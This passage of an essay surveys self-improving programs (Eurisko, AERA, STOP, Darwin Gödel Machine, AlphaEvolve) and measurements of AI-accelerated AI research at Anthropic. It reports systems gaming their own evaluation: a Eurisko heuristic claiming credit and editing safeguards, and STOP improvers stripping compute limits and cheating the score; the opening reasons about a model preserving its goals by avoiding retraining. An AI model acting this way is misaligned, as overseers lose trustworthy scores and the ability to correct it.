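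The risk to a model's goals also depends on which kind of self-improvement it uses. Editing the scaffold doesn't change the weights, so most of what guides the model's behaviour stays the same, although new instructions can still change how it acts. Any further training changes the weights and may change the goals too. A model that acts to preserve its goals would therefore have a reason to edit only its scaffold, but it would miss any improvements that only training can produce.

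## Programs that have rewritten their own code

Several programs have edited parts of themselves and become better at their tasks. Each also had parts that it could not change or that broke when it edited them, and these largely determined where its progress stopped.

### Eurisko: rules that edit rules

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko "the best existing example of a seed AI" and thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages of his own project. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had earlier written AM, a program that searched for mathematical concepts using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM did well until it reached subjects that its heuristics didn't suit. Lenat wanted Eurisko to find new heuristics too.

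*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could edit another. One heuristic was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. Another, called H12, had often succeeded, so Eurisko made a more general copy of it. H12 began with a quick check that several conditions all held, and in the copy Eurisko changed "and" to "or", so that any one condition was enough. The copy passed the check much more often than H12 but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tested these, recorded the results and kept two. The edit had failed, but Eurisko had become slightly better at editing its heuristics, which is recursive self-improvement on a very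 small scale.

Eurisko's most famous success was winning a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional design with twenty large ships. The program varied the design, simulated battles between the variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of a single type that was slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost only 5, but the enemy had started with just 20 and lost its last one in the fifth exchange. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour.

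Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and after every 12 hours or so he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He wrote that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* mentions only "some help from its inventor", which understates Lenat's role by his own estimate.

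The winning designs also mostly exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat chose Traveller because few people had explored its rules and a computer could simulate the battles. Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to elementary mathematics, which people have studied for thousands of years.

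### Why Eurisko worked, and where it stopped

According to Lenat, success depends on the notation a program uses for whatever it is changing. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short program in the language Lisp. The test for "a set whose members are all sets" takes about two lines. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produce good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related.

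When Lenat first applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were nearly always useless. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, an "if" part and a "then" part. Over six years he divided these blocks into dozens of labelled slots, such as one for conditions that are quick to check and one for what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko eventually added slots of its own, about one for every seven new heuristics.

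Eurisko could also edit its control code, which chose the task to work on and the heuristics to apply. Lenat reports that this "has always resulted in bugs", so Eurisko could improve its heuristics but not its control code. He compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which a random change is likely to cause an error.

Eurisko also had trouble judging its own improvements. Every heuristic had a score for how useful it had been, and one new heuristic quickly came close to the maximum of 1,000. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he finally moved a small amount of code where they couldn't edit it. Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had written, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

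According to the forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, Lenat's later work based on Eurisko doesn't seem to have produced any other practical benefits.

### AERA: a seed that learned to give interviews

The research project that used the word "seed" most literally came thirty years later. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a design for control systems that start from a small amount of hand-written code and build the rest from experience. Their 2014 paper on the work is titled *Bounded seed-AGI*.

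Their prototype, S1, learned to conduct an interview by watching two people do it. The people sat at computers and saw each other as animated figures with a table of objects between them. The seed for the first experiment contained:

- four commands: move a hand, grab, release and point
- a few categories for what S1 could perceive, such as an object's colour and who was speaking
- models of what the commands do, for instance that a grabbed object moves with the hand
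- goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which S1 achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question

When a prediction failed, or S1 reached a goal unexpectedly, it wrote a new model of what might have caused this. The new model started with a low reliability rating, so it had little influence until its predictions had come true often enough. S1 removed models that performed badly. It relied on experience instead of the proofs used by the Gödel machine. Nivel and colleagues rejected proofs because searching for them would probably take far too much computing power. They also didn't think S1 needed protection against destructive rewrites, because it changed only a very small part of itself at a time.

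In the first experiment, one person told the other to pick up blocks and put them elsewhere. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, then took over either role without an error. It had also learned to get an object moved by asking the other person. In the second experiment, the two people discussed recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 started without a grammar and needed about 20 hours of observation, but again made no errors. When an interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions, S1 interrupted to finish on time. It had seen interviewers interrupt near the end of an interview, but never in this situation.

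The designers did not let S1 rewrite the part that managed its goals, since it might then have escaped the limits they had set. This is why they call its self-improvement "bounded". This rule is stricter than Yudkowsky's, because he wanted an AI to be able to correct its goals if its programmers had made a mistake.

The experiments measured how well S1 gave interviews, not whether it became better at learning. AERA could model its own operation and turn well-tested routines into faster machine code, but S1 did neither in the experiments. It learned only by watching and could not run its own experiments to test its guesses. Nivel and colleagues left open whether the method would work for much larger tasks. Thórisson has continued to work on the approach, for instance in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (2020).

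The seed was small only because the architecture that ran it already had mechanisms for learning, planning and directing attention. AERA is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation that a seed AI would take a lot of work to build.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Lenat had to split his code into three-line pieces because Eurisko changed code without understanding much of it. A language model trained on a large amount of human-written code can rewrite a whole page, and the result often works.

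Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used this ability to make a program improve itself. They wrote a short "seed improver", which takes another program and a way to score it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code as the program to improve:

*I*<sub>new</sub> = *I*<sub>old</sub>(*û*, *I*<sub>old</sub>, *L*)

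Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the language model and *û* is the score. An improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of test problems.

The main test problem was to find a hidden rule for labelling strings of ten zeros and ones. The rule labels each string by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. The average score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 suggested established search methods, such as keeping several promising solutions at once or combining parts of different ones. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other problems without changing it further. On one kind of logic puzzle, it scored 75 per cent and the seed improver 21 per cent, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the scores were only 22.1 and 20.6 per cent.

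The same loop made the improver worse when it ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models. This fits Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement can't get far without significant intelligence to begin with.

The improver could change all its own code but not the language model, so Zelikman and colleagues don't consider this full recursive self-improvement. They also saw behavior like that of Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic. When they put limits on computing time in the improver's instructions, later versions removed the limits and tried to cheat on the score. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function, much as Lenat had moved code out of Eurisko's reach.

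### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented case is the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold. The name combines Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with Darwinian evolution. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to such an agent improves it. For instance, a new tool for running tests might help one model and hinder another. So they tested changes instead, and kept a growing archive of agents rather than a single program.

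The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working "children" so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, such as letting the agent view part of a file, and words it as a request to a software engineer.
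3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes the child.
4. The child tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents gets another 140.
5. The program adds the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

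The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves half the tasks but already has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to become the next parent.

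The program ran 80 cycles on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In another run, on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

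Every agent in the SWE-bench run used the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only the scaffold changed. The agents could not edit the archive or the formula for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its training program and train a new model, but they left this for later because of the cost.

Tests were expensive even without training. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so the 60-task tests alone cost about $14,000. In the original idea of a seed AI, a test takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing.

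### How much of the gain was recursive?

An agent can get better at coding tasks without getting better at improving itself. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent did all the editing. It worked on ever better agents but never became a better editor itself. Two more versions tested the value of the archive. (Here the Polyglot scores are for a sample of 50 tasks, on which the best agent did better than on the full benchmark.)

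| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

An editor that never improved produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so the best estimate of what recursion added is the remaining 11 and 10 points. This is real recursive self-improvement, but it accounts for less than half of the gain. A more direct sign that the agents became better editors is that 51 per cent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent did all the editing. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run.

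The version that kept only its latest working agent is closest to the original seed AI, a single program that rewrites itself in place. It gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. A version that always edited its best agent did much better, but still much worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents, so a program that always built on its current best agent might never have reached their descendants.

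Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffold with other models to find out whether it was better in general or only suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The improvements from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for the tests, added only a little over one point with each of the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the SWE-bench results support this much better than the Polyglot ones.

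In the SWE-bench run, o1 was given the hidden tests for a task when it proposed an improvement, so its proposals could have revealed the answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues read the changes and found no sign of this. The best agent matched the best human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial ones. Nobody knows whether more cycles would have closed the gap.

### The successors of 2026

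Newer systems mostly change how the program selects agents or decides what to edit. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a mismatch between how well an agent codes and how much its descendants improve. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the tasks but its descendants average 35 per cent, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 45 per cent. A program that selects agents by their own scores would choose the first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's potential from its descendants' scores, so it would choose the second.

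Judging an agent by its descendants recovers part of what the Darwin Gödel Machine lost when it gave up proofs. The proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine cover everything that may follow from a rewrite, including later rewrites, whereas a benchmark score measures only what an agent can do now. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* shows that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of an agent's descendants could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In practice, the program can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests.

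The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also base edits on an agent's attempts at several tasks, or on how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task. They prove that this speeds up progress in a simplified mathematical model, and confirm it in simulations.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, two other systems edit the code around a language model, but with fewer restrictions on what they can edit or when. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them, which has led to gains in more than one field, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task instead of waiting for the next generation.

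Scores have risen, but better self-improvement methods may not be the only reason. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one system from 2026 that solves 56.7 per cent of a 60-task version of SWE-bench and another that solves 78.3 per cent, as well as 93.3 per cent of Polyglot. The second system uses a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its lead may come from a better method of self-improvement, a better model or both. The SWE-bench sample is also small, with each task worth 1.7 percentage points.

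Cheating on the tests is still a concern. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also mentions AIDE², a system that modifies itself and keeps each change only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the test makes cheating harder, which is also why Lenat moved code out of Eurisko's reach.

### AlphaEvolve: improving the training code

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. Although it doesn't rewrite itself, it has made the kind of language model it runs on cheaper to train, which the self-editing agents have not done.

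*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary system. A language model writes variations on some of the better programs in a pool. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new programs, and the best go back into the pool. Unlike random mutation, a language model can make two changes at once when neither would work alone, as in the faster concept search.

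People still set the goal, describe the problem, provide a first program and write the evaluator. This can be most of the work, because the evaluator must reward only what people want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the goals before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The programmers in the concept search example had the same difficulty when their measure left out the storage that new concepts needed.

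*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists several uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up the code that multiplies matrices. Matrices are large tables of numbers, and multiplying them makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one piece of this code 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. The overall saving was smaller because, judging by these two figures, that code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

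AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so an AI system helped to train its own successors. But the feedback loop is weak, since a 100-day training run would end only one day earlier. The faster code also does the same calculations, so it makes the next model faster or cheaper to train but no more capable, unless Google uses the savings for more training.

### How they measure up to the definition

The table compares the main systems with each part of Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI, and with human ability.

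| System | Understands itself | Modifies itself | Becomes better at improving itself | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Partly: has descriptions of its heuristics and some of its code | Heuristics and slots, but changes to control code caused bugs | A little: learned some rules for editing rules | Won two tournaments with Lenat's help |
| AERA (S1) | Partly: can model its own operation, but didn't do so in the tests | Adds and removes small models, but can't change how it manages its goals | Not tested | Matched people in two kinds of simple interview |
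| Self-Taught Optimizer | Reads the improver's code, but not GPT-4's weights | The whole improver, but not GPT-4 | Yes, over one to three rounds | No comparison |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Reads the scaffold, but not the weights | The scaffold, but not the model or the archive | Yes: about 11 of 30 points on SWE-bench | Matched the best open-source agent designed by people |
| AlphaEvolve | No | No: improves programs that people give it | Indirectly: 1 per cent less training time for Gemini | Beat the best known results on some narrow problems |

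## How AI now helps to build AI, and the milestones used to measure it

AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of Gemini's training code. At the companies that build the leading models, AI now helps with nearly every step of building the next ones. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which covers the company's own work up to May 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model Claude look capable, but it explains how it obtained its figures, and some of them are unfavorable to Claude.

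### From an idea to a finished model

A new model begins with research ideas. At Anthropic, people still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when to give up on an approach. Claude is better at the smaller choices within a project. To measure this, Anthropic took records of researchers working with Claude in early 2026 and deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

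In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure includes only lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more if scripts and experimental code are included. People set the goal and review the result, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

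Models can also produce training **data**, as long as something can check their answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected AI to learn coding before research judgement, partly because a program can test code automatically. To teach judgement, people would have to design new exercises. For example, a model could predict the result of an experiment before it is run, or a model whose knowledge ends six months ago could guess which research has since succeeded. They admit that reliable answers for such exercises are hard to get. Running an experiment provides an answer, but someone has to pay for the compute.

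AI has made its clearest gains in running experiments. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs.

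Claude can also carry out a whole project that people have defined. In one demonstration, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

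Claude now does some of the emergency repairs during large training runs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two to three days. People still decide when a run starts, as Anthropic's leaders did when they postponed one until January.

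Both AI and people do the **evaluation**. A Claude judge decides whether Claude completed a coding session without needing correction. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge may be lenient, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work to better human work. However, it usually preferred the researchers' next steps to Claude's when the researchers' were good. People also have to write harder tests when the old ones become too easy for models. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

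### More code and faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what the figure could imply for research. It used a standard economic formula in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, their output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The note assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

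The note's conclusion that output at least doubled doesn't depend on this one formula. If every project instead needed fixed amounts of code and other work, engineers who spent half their day coding could finish at most twice as many projects, and write at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so either the other work limits them less than this assumes, or they are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa, who made the calculation, adds that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

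Sceptics think much of the extra code is of little value. In an October 2025 post, the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that hardly matters. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for the code they merge, so its quality would have had to fall a long way for this to be true.

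Good code can still have little value, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company did not save four years of an engineer's time. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked survey respondents separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work became.

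Staff estimates have other problems. In March 2026, the median guess among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such gains accurately. In METR's own study, AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

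Human review can limit how much coding agents speed up software development. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study, reported by Ars Technica, in which companies using coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. Anthropic reports that review has become a bottleneck there too, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

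OpenAI's public evidence has a similar weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure shows how much more its researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

### METR's estimate of a doubling

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. The best attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave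 it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The results depend on which models and methods the calculation uses.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
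|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

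METR's claim about the cause is less certain. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can examine part of the case for a doubling but must rely on METR's judgement about its cause.

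Anthropic's faster progress may instead come from a change in training methods. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, but each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, so both doublings may have the same cause. Epoch AI has also found that scores of reasoning models rise two to three times as fast as those of other models.

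This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI causes most of the acceleration now. Future scores could help to decide between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's. If Anthropic's pace stays roughly constant after its jump, as OpenAI's did, nostalgebraist's will look better. If the pace keeps rising while compute grows as before, METR's will look better. Both could also be partly right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matches the data well.

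### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
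2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for methods, to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in the acceleration, which means 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

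Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times, but Cotra describes the guess as very uncertain. The squaring assumes that σ, the measure of how easily labour replaces compute, equals 1. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour could at most double research output, so AI labour alone couldn't make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR's doubling is real, then either compute limits research less than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI's labour explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

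### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic had made such a doubling an official milestone, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Cotra describes two conditions for reaching it. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

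In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

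In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected progress. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold before any model has produced the doubling, which makes the threshold useful as an early warning but weaker as evidence.

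### Where Claude falls in Yudkowsky's epochs

Yudkowsky's 2002 epochs describe how the work of improving an AI passes from its programmers to the AI itself. In the third epoch, the AI does a significant part of the work while the programmers supply almost all the creativity. This fits Anthropic in mid-2026 fairly well, if creativity means choosing problems and directions. Within an experiment, however, Claude already makes the same kinds of improvement as people, which Yudkowsky placed in the fourth epoch. He expected programmers in that epoch still to be better at making these improvements, or at least to have more time, but Claude beats skilled people by a wide margin in Anthropic's speed test. Claude is therefore ahead of the fourth epoch at some tasks and behind it at others.

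In defining the epochs, Yudkowsky also assumed that each improvement goes into the AI that made it, but a better training program written by Claude helps only its successor. His scale divides the work between the AI and its programmers, whereas Anthropic's progress also depends on growing compute. A company that was short of chips could therefore move up the scale without improving its models any faster.

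The crossover, when AI does more than half the work of improving itself, is easier to connect with today's figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's estimates to mean that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On that reading, 0.7 of every 1.7 units of progress, or 41 per cent, depend on AI. By this measure, AI would reach the halfway point when it made progress twice as fast, which is also the pace in Anthropic's threshold. The measure is crude because the 0.7 depends on people too, and much of it would probably disappear if Anthropic removed its researchers instead of its AI.

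### The superhuman coder

The best-known modern alternative to seed AI as a milestone comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a path to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It depends on AI that automates one part of AI research, the coding. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a superhuman coder by four conditions:

- It can do the coding in AI research, such as setting up experiments, in any researcher's field. Thinking of ideas and deciding which to test are not part of the definition.
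- The company can run all the copies it needs on 5 per cent of its compute budget.
- There are 30 times as many copies as the company has human research engineers.
- On average, each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

A company with 200 research engineers would therefore have 6,000 copies. Each would finish in a day what takes the company's best engineer a month, so together they could do as much coding as 180,000 such engineers. The other 95 per cent of the compute would remain for experiments, training and users.

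Research would speed up far less than this suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but algorithmic progress only about 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. In their picture, top scientists direct large teams of AI coders. They then expect AI to take over the remaining research work:

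| Milestone | Algorithmic progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date, if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times as fast | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
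| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the four years of work before the superhuman AI researcher would take about four months, because AI would speed it up by a factor that rises from 5 to 25. They also give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. They assume no growth in training compute and rely heavily on judgement. The range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

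The speed-up of 5 covers only algorithmic progress, so it is not directly comparable to METR's doubling of overall progress. Cotra's figure of 2 to 3 times for better methods is more comparable. If that figure is right, Anthropic already has a good part of the acceleration that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder, although its AI does not yet meet the definition of one. People there still do some of the coding and review much of the rest.

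### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

When they published the scenario, some of its authors expected a superhuman coder later than 2027. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. One of their methods extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew how long the tasks would have to be to indicate a superhuman coder. Lifland's central guess was tasks that take a person ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. A bug in another of their models exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress before the milestone. In one example, the model used a speedup of 3.06 times at the halfway point, when the correct figure was 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the model's median date by about nine months.

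AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define its arrival as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition depends only on whether the AI is worth more to the company than the engineers are, without specifying an exact number of copies or their speed.

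In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast this milestone by extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. After considering other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

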